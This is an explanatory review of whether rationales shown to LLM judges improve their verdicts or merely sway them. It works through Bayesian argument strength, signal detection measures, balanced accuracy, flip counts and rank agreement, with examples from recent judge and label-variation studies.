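# Does giving an LLM judge a rationale change its verdict, and is the change informed or merely persuaded?

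## What does it mean to give a judge a rationale, and when would it count as help?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, accepts or rejects, compares or ranks answers, usually ones written by other language models. Researchers adopted LLM judges because human evaluation is costly and hard to scale, and older automatic metrics miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. The judge often sees other text besides the answer, such as the steps that led to it, a defence of it, or somebody's objections to it. Text like this, which gives reasons for or against an answer, is called a rationale, whoever wrote it. Rationales can change verdicts, but it is harder to establish whether the judge has learned something about the answer or has only been persuaded by a well-written case.

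### Judges, formats and uses

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows a survey by Li and colleagues in treating a judge as a function. Its inputs are the item to evaluate, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer, which the experimenter takes to be correct. The evaluation is pointwise when the judge sees one answer at a time, pairwise when it picks the better of two, and listwise when it ranks several.

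The simplest pointwise verdict is accept or reject. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and then converts them to accept or reject. Other systems use a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. A score can also come from a rubric. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the judge decides separately whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) explains that pointwise scores can be converted into a ranking by sorting them, and pairwise choices by a vote or tournament.

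A reference answer makes the judge's job easier. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had judges rate single outputs from 1 to 5, took the higher-rated output of each pair as the winner, and compared the results with human preferences. Across 11 open models, agreement averaged 73.6% with a reference and 67.8% without. But references can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Without a reference, the judge has only its own knowledge, the question and its materials, and whatever text comes with the answer, so this is where a rationale can most help or mislead it.

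Developers use judges' verdicts to benchmark models, label data and train new models. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score for a model's response becomes the reward. The same judge may also be used to test the trained model. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system for generating scoring rubrics, trained a model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the responses at both stages, although the final test used rubrics written by experts. If a judge used in both stages were too easily swayed by confident explanations, training could reward them and the test could fail to reveal the problem.

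The verdict format affects how useful a judge is for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as training rewards, and ratings gave the better mean test score in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. The training method, GRPO, learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when the judge marks every response "true". The format also limits which changes an experimenter can detect. A rationale that moves a judge from 10% to 45% confidence may change a score without changing a "reject" verdict.

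### What a judge may be shown

A reasoning chain is the step-by-step text that the answering model produced before its answer. Models trained to reason write one by default, so it is easy to pass on to a judge. A post-hoc justification is an argument for the answer that a model or a person writes once the answer is fixed. The two can be hard to tell apart. Cai and colleagues, whose judges assess answers to questions about images, had one model write both. It produced the chain along with the answer, and wrote the justification without seeing the chain. Three models, including the one that wrote the texts, then rated them for persuasive rhetoric on a scale from 1 to 5. The chains averaged 1.51 and the justifications 1.52.

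A critique assesses an answer from outside and may well find fault with it. Given two answers, it can explain why one is better. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) concerns such notes, which name the criterion that decided the preference.

The judge may also receive arguments for every option. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had "advocate" models write arguments of varying quality for each side, then gave a judge model the facts and a selection of these arguments.

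Researchers often also use "rationale" for the explanation that the judge itself writes, which is different from a rationale it is given. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write its reasoning and then a score, and the guide calls such output a rationale. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) specifies a verdict and probabilities "with no rationale", which restricts only what the judge writes. An experimenter can vary what the judge reads and what it writes separately. For example, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges long reasoning chains but allowed them only a one-word verdict.

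One of their examples illustrates the comparison. Its question comes from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, and its answer comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The wording below is condensed.

| Part of the prompt | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Judge whether the answer is correct. Reply "certain" if sure that it is, otherwise "uncertain". | The same, plus a note on which part is the model's reasoning and which part is its answer. |
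| Question | When did Toyota first come to the United States? | When did Toyota first come to the United States? |
| Reasoning | None | Toyota began exporting to the US in the 1950s. The first Toyota sold there was a Toyopet, in 1958, and the first dealership dates from that year. Some sources may give 1957 for the first import, but 1958 is the accepted answer. |
| Answer | 1958 | 1958 |

The reference answer, which the judge does not see, is 1957, so the chain contains both an argument for the wrong answer and a clue to the right one. A judge could become more confident in 1958, or could notice the remark about 1957 and begin to doubt 1958.

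Tu and colleagues define the effect of the reasoning as the verdict with it minus the verdict without it, counting "certain" as 1 and "uncertain" as 0. This difference shows whether the reasoning changed the verdict, but deciding whether the verdict should have changed requires a standard from outside the experiment.

### Informative and persuasive rationales

Psychologists who study argument have faced the same problem with human readers. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, points out that pre-testing arguments on a group of people shows which ones they found strong, and leaves open whether they were right to. Hahn's proposed standard is Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a judge it reads:

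odds that the answer is correct, after the rationale = odds before × (probability of seeing this rationale if the answer is correct ÷ probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A rationale should move the judge only to the extent that it is more likely to appear with a correct answer than with a wrong one. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) treat the strength of an argument as depending on this ratio and the reader's prior belief. Hahn's example is the argument that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects. If nobody ran any trials, the absence of findings is equally likely for safe and dangerous drugs, so the argument gives no reason to believe the drug is safe, however reasonable it sounds.

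Suppose a judge starts with a 50% chance that the answer is correct. If the rationale is a fluent defence that a model could have written equally well for any answer, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose the rationale contains a step the judge can check, and steps of this type hold for 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the judge checks the step and it holds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

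The checkable step can also fail. It does so for 10% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1 to 7, and the probability drops to 12.5%. From even odds the step holds in 60% of cases and fails in 40%, and the average of the two results, weighted accordingly, is 50% again. This is true of evidence generally. A judge that uses rationales as Bayes' rule prescribes becomes surer of some answers and less sure of others, but its average confidence does not rise merely because it now reads rationales. (The number of accepted answers may still change, since acceptance depends on which side of a threshold each case lands.)

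An informative rationale makes the verdict depend more on whether the answer is correct. A persuasive rationale moves the verdict towards the rationale's own conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is correct. One rationale can do both, for instance when a judge at even odds verifies the step above and jumps to 99%, which is higher than the step justifies. Even good evidence doesn't always justify accepting an answer. In one of Tu and colleagues' test sets, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. A judge who starts from that figure and verifies the same step should reach just under 48%, so the answer would still be more likely wrong than right.

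The likelihood ratio depends on how the rationale was produced as well as on its content. In *The Bottom Line*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and an arguer who works for whichever box's owner pays more. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that box B holds the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in favour of B. Once the conclusion is written, the arguments added above it cannot make it any more likely to be true. If someone instead lists all the signs first and then draws a conclusion from them, that conclusion does depend on the evidence about the boxes. A post-hoc justification resembles the hired arguer's page, while a reasoning chain resembles the second person's page if its steps actually determined the answer.

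The signs on the arguer's page may be real, but how strongly they support the conclusion depends on how the arguer selected them. Yudkowsky's sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips beforehand, the odds that the coin favours heads are 8 to 1, or 89%. If the speaker reports every head and leaves out the tails, the same report means the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%. A model told to defend a given answer is much closer to the speaker who leaves out the tails.

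A one-sided defence can still be evidence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, "g", observes that a case exactly as good as one would expect from a skilled arguer with balanced evidence should leave the estimate at one half, while a better case should raise it and a worse one lower it. So a post-hoc justification carries information to the extent that wrong answers are harder to defend well. But language models can write a competent-sounding defence of almost anything, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1 unless the judge can test what the defence contains.

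This section uses Bayes' rule as a standard for comparison, whether or not judges follow it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that language models come fairly close to following it, but deviate in predictable ways even when the prompt tells them to apply it. The standard also assumes that there is a right answer. Suttle and Lillis chose cases on which competent lawyers disagree, so they could not test whether arguments brought the judge closer to the truth. Instead, they measured how much the outcome depended on the quality of the advocate. They describe a good judge as open to persuasion, but not so open that the more skilful advocate wins regardless of the merits, and that goal still applies when there is a right answer.

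### Should the reasoning count at all?

Some would leave the rationale out. Tu and colleagues note that if the only question is whether the final answer is correct, a judge that follows its instructions strictly should give the same verdict with or without the reasoning. They add that reasoning models mostly learn from whether their final answers are right, with no explicit supervision of the steps, so flawed reasoning can end in a correct answer. A judge that rejects such an answer because of the reasoning has made a mistake. The pipeline in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and correct Humanity's Last Exam, follows this principle. It has a model solve each problem in detailed steps, then extracts only the final answer "to reduce evaluation noise".

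Tu and colleagues also give the opposing argument that sound reasoning often goes with a correct answer and so helps to identify one. On the Bayesian view, this is the stronger position in principle. The instruction defines what the judge has to determine, but it doesn't require the judge to ignore evidence about it. The calculation already accounts for correct answers with flawed reasoning. In the worked example, one in eight answers with a failed step is correct. Rejecting all eight would rule out seven wrong answers and one right one, while a judge that reports 12.5% instead of "no" still allows for the possibility that the answer is correct.

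Proof graders count the reasoning because the argument is itself the candidate answer, so proof grading is not a clear precedent for judging an answer that comes with a rationale. Under the grader prompt in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a proof can earn up to seven points, with full marks reserved for complete, rigorous solutions. Missing steps also count in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where judges mark students' solutions. Graders can still misjudge the argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that gave credit to elaborate proofs whose central claim was false, though it was about as likely to mark a proof more than a point too low (12.2% of cases) as too high (10.8%).

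Tu and colleagues raise a more serious, practical objection to showing the judge the reasoning. They doubt that a model unable to tell whether an answer is correct can assess the reasoning behind it, since that means verifying several steps instead of one result. This seems right for questions of fact. A judge that does not know when Toyota reached the United States is unlikely to know when Toyota's first dealership there opened, so the reasoning adds claims that the judge may believe but probably can't check. Mathematics is less clear-cut, because the reasoning may include a factorisation that the judge could not have found but can easily check by multiplying. The reasoning then supplies evidence that the answer alone lacked.

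## How can better judgement be told from greater leniency?

A rationale that makes a judge more lenient will usually make it accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The judge's accuracy may then rise or fall, depending on how many answers of each kind the test contains, so a higher accuracy score does not show that the rationale improved its judgement. Researchers have to measure separately how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers in general. Signal detection theory provides a measure of each.

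### Discriminability and criterion

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who study a set of faces and then have to pick them out from new ones. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and gets 84% right. The second says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and gets 74% right. According to the theory, their memories are equally good, and the second person scores lower only because they say "old" more readily.

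Applied to a judge, signal detection theory assumes that each answer looks correct to some degree. Right answers look more correct on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers look more correct than some right ones. The judge accepts every answer above a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion lets in more answers of both kinds. The only way to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones is to reduce the overlap.

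Confusing better judgement with greater leniency can lead to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recount that radiologists in the 1940s found that they classified the same X-rays differently. Part of the reason was that they used different thresholds for calling an image abnormal, which training them to see better would not have fixed. Radiologists then learned to read every image with a low threshold and re-read the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

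Let H be right-answer acceptance, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F be wrong-answer acceptance, the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Discriminability (d') and the criterion (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2. The conversion matters because the same movement of the threshold changes a percentage much more near the middle of the distribution than in its tails. Moving by one standard deviation raises 50% to about 84%, but raises 84% only to about 98%.

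A d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and higher values mean it separates them better. A c of 0 puts the threshold midway between the two groups. A negative c means the judge is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict. Both people in Wixted's example have a d' of about 2, but c is 0 for one and −1 for the other.

### A worked example

A hypothetical judge accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. When given a rationale, it accepts 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

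Without the rationale, the judge accepts 70% of right answers (z = 0.52) and 40% of wrong ones (z = −0.25), so d' is about 0.78 and c is about −0.14. With it, the judge accepts 85% of right answers (z = 1.04) and 60% of wrong ones (z = 0.25), so d' is still about 0.78 but c has fallen to about −0.64. The judge has lowered its threshold by about half a standard deviation and separates right from wrong as well as before. Its judgement looks worse in percentage points, because acceptance rose by 20 points for wrong answers and only 15 for right ones, but both increases are 0.51 standard deviations.

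Accuracy gives three different accounts of this one change:

| Share of answers that are correct | Accuracy without the rationale | Accuracy with the rationale | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 80.5% | +11.5 |
| 50% | 65% | 62.5% | −2.5 |
| 20% | 62% | 49% | −13 |

In the top row, for example, the accuracy with the rationale is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5%. The rationale appears to help if more than about 57% of the answers in the test set are correct, and to do harm if fewer are. An experimenter who tests rationales on the output of a strong model, most of whose answers are right, could therefore report a benefit, while another who uses harder questions could report harm from the same judge and the same kind of rationale.

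The judge does give more correct verdicts in the top row, but a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would score 90% on that set. The rationale has only moved the judge part of the way towards accepting everything, which an instruction to be less strict might do more simply. By contrast, a rationale that raises H from 70% to 85% and lowers F from 40% to 25% raises d' to 1.71, barely moves c, and improves accuracy on all three test sets. An informative rationale should produce this pattern.

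### Does balancing the test set solve the problem?

One common fix is to give right and wrong answers equal weight, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* for judges that see one answer at a time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so it does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. The paper describes two judges that had to find safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge missed more violations but had higher ordinary accuracy, 90% against 85%. Its balanced accuracy was lower, 75% against 81%.

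Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold. It falls from 65% to 62.5% for the invented judge, even though the judge's d' has not changed. Models with opposite faults can also have similar balanced accuracy. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when to call an outside tool, and two of the models reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

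A fall in balanced accuracy does matter to anyone who uses the judge to compare models. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between two models' success rates is the true difference multiplied by H − F. With the invented judge, two models that really differ by 10 points would appear to differ by 3 points without rationales and 2.5 with them. A model that is right half the time would seem right 55% of the time without rationales and 72.5% with them. Greater leniency can therefore make a benchmark less accurate even if the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

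A rationale can also make a judge stricter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations met all the user's requirements and others broke one. The judges saw each recommendation either alone or with an account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, a detailed account cut accuracy from 80% to 70%. The judges accepted almost no wrong recommendations with or without it, but their acceptance of right ones fell from 61% to 40%. In the convention used here, c rose from 0.94 to 1.59. The paper's own c goes down as judges become stricter, because it counts a rejection as the "yes" response.

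Whether such a shift is bad depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations are wrong, the stricter behaviour is better only when accepting a wrong one is about fifteen times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

### Pairwise choices, scores and rankings

When a judge picks the better of two answers, it applies no threshold for acceptance, and Wixted considers percent correct a fine measure for such tasks. But a rationale attached to one answer can reintroduce bias. If rationales support the better answer in 80% of pairs, a judge that always follows the rationale scores 80% without comparing the answers. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for pairs in which the rationale supports the better answer and pairs in which it supports the worse one.

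Researchers can also count flips, the pairs on which the judge changes its choice after seeing the rationale. A helpful flip turns a wrong choice into a right one, and a harmful flip does the reverse. McNemar's test (1947) uses only these flips. If the rationale makes no difference to accuracy, each flip is as likely to be helpful as harmful. Suppose that on 300 pairs there are 20 helpful flips and 8 harmful ones. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.6% of the time. With 100 helpful flips and 88 harmful ones, accuracy rises by the same four points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The judge has also reversed its choice on 188 of the 300 pairs, which the accuracy figures do not show.

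Some verdicts would flip even without a rationale. Chen and colleagues ran every prompt three times, and one of their judges, MiniMax M2.5, gave inconsistent verdicts on 16.8% of the prompts, compared with about 1% for the two Claude Opus models. An experimenter needs to know this rate before attributing flips to the rationale. Repeated runs on one item are not independent evidence, so Chen and colleagues based their statistics on the 19 tasks rather than the thousands of verdicts.

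Researchers can count flips in accept-or-reject verdicts too, separately for right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues, whose benchmark of image questions uses d' and c, warn against reporting flips only as a percentage of the wrong answers the judge first rejected. The flip rate is 50% both for a judge that rejected 80 wrong answers and now accepts 40 of them and for one that rejected 4 and now accepts 2.

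For numerical scores, the simplest counterpart is the average change for right answers and, separately, for wrong ones. Reporting only one of these is risky, as research on misinformation shows. Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks used to spread false stories, and early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, report that a later reanalysis found players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones in only two of the data sets. In the others, the game had mostly made people more sceptical of all news, true or false. When Seabrooke and colleagues retested one of the two exceptions on 150 Indian participants, varying which headlines came before the game and which after, the improvement did not reappear.

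Even the gap between the two averages can shrink when the judge still tells right answers from wrong ones equally well. Suppose a judge gives every right answer 9 out of 10 and every wrong answer 6, and a rationale raises each score by two points, up to the maximum of 10. The scores become 10 and 8, so the gap falls from 3 to 2, but every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one. A better measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, which is 100% in this example both with and without the rationale. This chance equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots H against F as the threshold moves along the scale.

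Rankings call for another measure. Kendall's tau compares a judge's ranking with a reference ranking, pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five answers make ten pairs. If the judge orders eight pairs the same way as the reference and two the opposite way, tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and a reversed ranking gives −1.

Tau uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a rationale that raises every score equally, even if a dozen wrong answers then pass. It also treats all pairs alike. Swapping the best two answers gives a tau of 0.8, and so does swapping the worst two, but only the first swap changes the winner. When a judge gives many answers the same score, different versions of tau handle the ties differently, so a study should state which version it used.

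### When d' and c mislead

Calculating d' from one H and one F assumes that both groups of answers follow bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models, using the probabilities they assigned to their own answers to factual questions. The widths were unequal in all 42 conditions, with a larger spread for correct answers. Equal widths would give a line with a slope of 1 on a graph of z(H) against z(F), but most of Cacioli's slopes were between about 0.5 and 0.85. These figures may not carry over to judges, because the models were not judging other models' answers, but they make equal widths an unsafe assumption.

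If the slope for the invented judge were 0.6, lowering the threshold alone until F reached 60% would raise H to about 80%, and d' would drop from 0.78 to 0.58 with no loss of ability. The judge's H reached 85%, so on this assumption its discrimination improved, and it would be wrong to conclude that it had only become more lenient.

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, ran thousands of simulated memory experiments in which two conditions differed only in bias. Percent correct, d' and the area under the curve all reported differences in discrimination too often. They recommend d_a, which allows for unequal widths:

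d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the slope, and when it equals 1 the formula reduces to d'. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that accept-or-reject verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether the widths are equal. Graded ratings make this possible because each step on the scale is a separate threshold with its own H and F. This is a good reason to collect ratings even if the final verdict is binary.

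Estimates are also unstable when an acceptance rate is near 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those limits. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers in each group. A judge that rejects all of 57 wrong answers then has a z(F) of −2.38. If it rejected all of 570, z(F) would be −3.13, and its d' would be 0.75 higher only because the test was longer.

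This affects the restaurant study, in which each judge saw 57 wrong recommendations per condition and rejected nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues report that d' for the five judges together rose from 2.42 to 2.66, and conclude that the whole loss of accuracy came from a change in the criterion, c. Yet for the judge that changed most, Qwen3-Next-80B, d' calculated from their figures for c and for wrongly rejected answers fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. Neither result is secure, because once a judge rejects every wrong answer, becoming stricter can only make it reject more right answers, which the formula counts as lost discriminability. The acceptance rates are safer evidence here.

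Small samples make d' imprecise even in the middle of the range. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error on the invented judge's d' is about ±0.36, nearly half its value. If a study of that size finds no significant change in d', discriminability may still have changed.

Dong and colleagues note that the criterion, c, depends on the examples in a benchmark, because more plausible wrong answers move the midpoint from which it is measured, so it is safest to compare values of c on the same answers, with and without the rationale. A judge may also simply prefer one word. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "no" meant "act", the apparent caution of four of 16 models turned out to be mostly a preference for answering "no".

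Finally, H and F require a correct answer for every item. If the official answer is wrong, as with some of the physics questions described earlier, a rationale that leads the judge to the truth counts as harmful persuasion. Where there is no agreed answer, as in Suttle and Lillis's appeal cases, researchers can use the majority opinion of human raters instead. But d' then measures how well the judge predicts the majority, and a rationale that leads the judge to a reasonable minority view lowers d'.

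## Do rationales bring a judge's rankings closer to people's?

When careful people disagree about an answer, researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the whole spread of human verdicts instead of the majority opinion. In a series of papers, Beiduo Chen of LMU Munich and various co-authors find that explanations in the prompt usually bring a judge closer to people, and they take closer agreement as a sign that the explanations are good. The finding is mostly well supported, but the inference is weaker, because a judge can also move closer to people by copying a preference that the explanations reveal.

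### Human label variation

Most of this research uses natural language inference, a task in which people read a context and decide whether a statement is true given that context (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). Here is an invented item:

- Context: The committee met twice in March and postponed its decision.
- Statement: The committee has not decided yet.

Someone who takes the context as the latest news will choose entailment, while someone who thinks the committee may have decided in April will choose neutral. Suppose that 55 of 100 people choose entailment, 40 neutral and 5 contradiction. The 40 who choose neutral have not made a mistake. Researchers call legitimate disagreement among people who label the same item "human label variation", to distinguish it from slips of attention.

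A judge can match people on such an item by reproducing their shares or by putting the three labels in the same order. If it gives entailment 85%, neutral 10% and contradiction 5%, the order is right but it gives entailment far too much probability. Thirty points of probability would have to move to match the human shares, so the total variation distance between the two is 0.30, where 0 is a perfect match.

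### Explanations as a substitute for a survey

*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few explained labels could replace a survey of 100 people. The researchers used 341 items from VariErr NLI, a dataset in which four linguists chose labels and explained their choices. The target was the set of labels from 100 crowd workers for the same items in another dataset, ChaosNLI. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered each item as a multiple-choice question, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. The prompt contained the item alone, the item with four explanations, or the item with four explanations each ending in "so I choose" and the label.

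Llama 3's average distance from the crowd was 0.284 with the item alone. Reading all four explanations together lowered it to 0.281, and adding the labels, which state the conclusions, lowered it to 0.266. Five-sixths of this small gain therefore came from the labels. The explanations helped Mixtral more, lowering its distance from 0.340 to 0.306, and the labels lowered it to 0.286. However, guessing one third for every label scores 0.350, so with the item alone Mixtral was only slightly better than a guess that ignores the item.

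On another measure, distance correlation, adding the stated labels ("so I choose...") to the explanations did not help. This measure is high when items that divide people in similar ways also get similar probabilities from the model, and a uniform guess scores 0. Llama 3 scored 0.69 without explanations, 0.75 with them, and 0.73 with both explanations and labels. The explanations therefore contributed something that the stated labels did not, although a reader can often guess the author's label from the explanation.

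Human explanations are expensive, so Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, had models write them. The models listed all the reasons they could find for each label, so these are post-hoc justifications. When Llama 3 received one explanation for each label, its distance from the crowd grew from 0.284 to 0.310. The researchers then matched the explanations to the linguists' labels, giving three for entailment and one for neutral if the linguists had voted that way. The distance fell to 0.266, about the same as with human explanations (0.269). GPT-4o, which started at 0.289, improved slightly with one explanation per label (0.275) and much more with matched ones (0.226).

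The same model wrote the explanations in both conditions. The matched set gave the judge better information mainly because it included the result of a small human vote.

The vote alone was not enough, though. In a further test on Llama 3, the researchers replaced the linguists' explanations with ones the model had written for the same labels on other items. The tally of labels stayed the same, but agreement with people fell clearly and the judge's probabilities became more even. So the content of the explanations did affect the judge, at least when it had nothing to do with the item. An irrelevant explanation might also lead a judge to give less weight to the label that comes with it. Giving the judge the labels without explanations would have been a cleaner test, but neither paper lists such a prompt.

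One result from the same paper counts against using agreement to measure the quality of explanations. A human annotator read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 items and approved those that described the texts faithfully and gave a relevant reason for a reasonable label. The researchers then replaced some of the linguists' explanations with either approved or rejected ones. Llama 3's distance from the crowd was 0.274 with the approved explanations and 0.271 to 0.273 with the rejected ones. These differences are tiny and depend on one person's judgement, but if agreement measured quality, the approved explanations should have brought Llama 3 closer to the crowd than the rejected ones did. The researchers suggest that the rejected explanations may have helped because they were more varied.

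### Statements taken from reasoning chains

In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took their explanations from reasoning chains, because a model compares the options in its chain before answering but considers each label separately when it writes post-hoc justifications.

One of their questions comes from Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Ash "redeemed themselves" by retaking a failed test, and the question is whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The chain from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, finds something to be said for all three, and then settles on "accomplished". The method turns such a chain into a ranking in four steps:

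1. A reasoning model, either R1 or the smaller QwQ 32B, answers the question and produces a chain.
2. The same model goes through its chain and lists the sentences that support each option and those that oppose it. A related model without long reasoning puts the lists into a fixed format.
3. Two discourse segmenters, which are small models trained to divide text into units of meaning, cut up the original chain. One divides sentences into clauses, and the other finds clauses that begin with connectives such as "because" or "however". A program then replaces each listed statement with the most similar unit from the chain, to remove paraphrases and inventions.
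4. A small judge reads the question, the options and the statements for each option, and ranks the options. The judges were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The third step made the statements more faithful to the chain. An annotator extracted statements by hand from ten chains per dataset, and on VariErr NLI the third step raised the average similarity between the automatic and manual lists from 0.68 to 0.81. This shows the statements represent R1's reasoning well, but not that the reasoning is sound.

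The researchers compared rankings because exact shares depend heavily on who does the labelling. For 15 items that appear in four datasets with different annotators, only 2.2% of the comparisons between datasets gave identical shares, but 43.3% gave the same ranking.

The researchers obtained the judge's ranking in three ways. In direct ranking, the judge listed the option letters from best to worst. In the second, the judge chose one option, and the researchers ranked all the options by the score the model gave each letter as the first word of its reply. In the third, the judge rated the plausibility of each option from 1 to 5, and the researchers ordered the options by rating.

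The table shows how closely the Qwen judge's direct rankings match people's, measured by Kendall's tau (1 is complete agreement). The human rankings for VariErr NLI come from three groups of annotators' labels. Those for Social IQa and CommonsenseQA (general-knowledge questions with five options each) come from five people's plausibility ratings.

| Text added to the question and options | VariErr NLI | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
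|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| R1's whole chain | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Supporting statements from R1's chain, after segmentation | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Opposing statements from R1's chain, after segmentation | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| R1's arguments written for every option | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Human explanations | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Supporting statements helped on all three datasets. They also raised the Llama judge's tau by 0.04 to 0.09. Statements from QwQ, a smaller model than R1, raised the Qwen judge's tau to 0.61, 0.64 and 0.64.

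Opposing statements did worse than supporting ones on every dataset in the table. They often did worse than no text, as with the Llama judge on Social IQa, where tau fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The Qwen judge was an exception on Social IQa. The researchers suggest that chains tend to be vague when they reject an option, and that judges may be more influenced by clearly worded support. If the second explanation is right, the statements work at least partly by persuasion, since a bad reason can be worded as clearly as a good one.

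The human explanations had very uneven effects. The researchers note that VariErr NLI usually has three to six clear explanations per item, each tied to a label, while the other two datasets have only sparse and often vague comments. The highest figure in the table, 0.74, is problematic because the linguists who wrote the VariErr NLI explanations also supplied some of the labels from which the researchers calculated the human ranking, so the explanations gave the judge part of the answer it was supposed to predict. Even so, the other two judges gained little from them, with Llama's tau rising from 0.41 to 0.44 and Mistral's from 0.48 to 0.50.

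Some of the gains also depend on how the researchers asked for the ranking. When the Qwen judge rated the options one at a time without any rationale, it reached 0.66 on Social IQa and 0.60 on CommonsenseQA, about as high as when it ranked them directly with R1's supporting statements. Adding the statements to the one-at-a-time ratings still raised the scores, by 0.04 and 0.07.

Mistral is the extreme case. When it ranked the Social IQa options directly, its tau rose from 0.06 without a rationale to 0.67 with R1's supporting statements. The tau based on its scores for the answer letters rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. Mistral apparently already had a reasonable preference among the options but failed to express it as a list, so the statements helped it produce a ranking much more than they changed its preference.

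### Is the judge copying a larger model?

R1 has about 660 billion parameters and the judges have 7 or 8 billion. If R1's rankings are closer to people's than a judge's are, the judge can improve by working out which option R1 preferred and adopting that preference, without understanding or checking any of R1's reasons.

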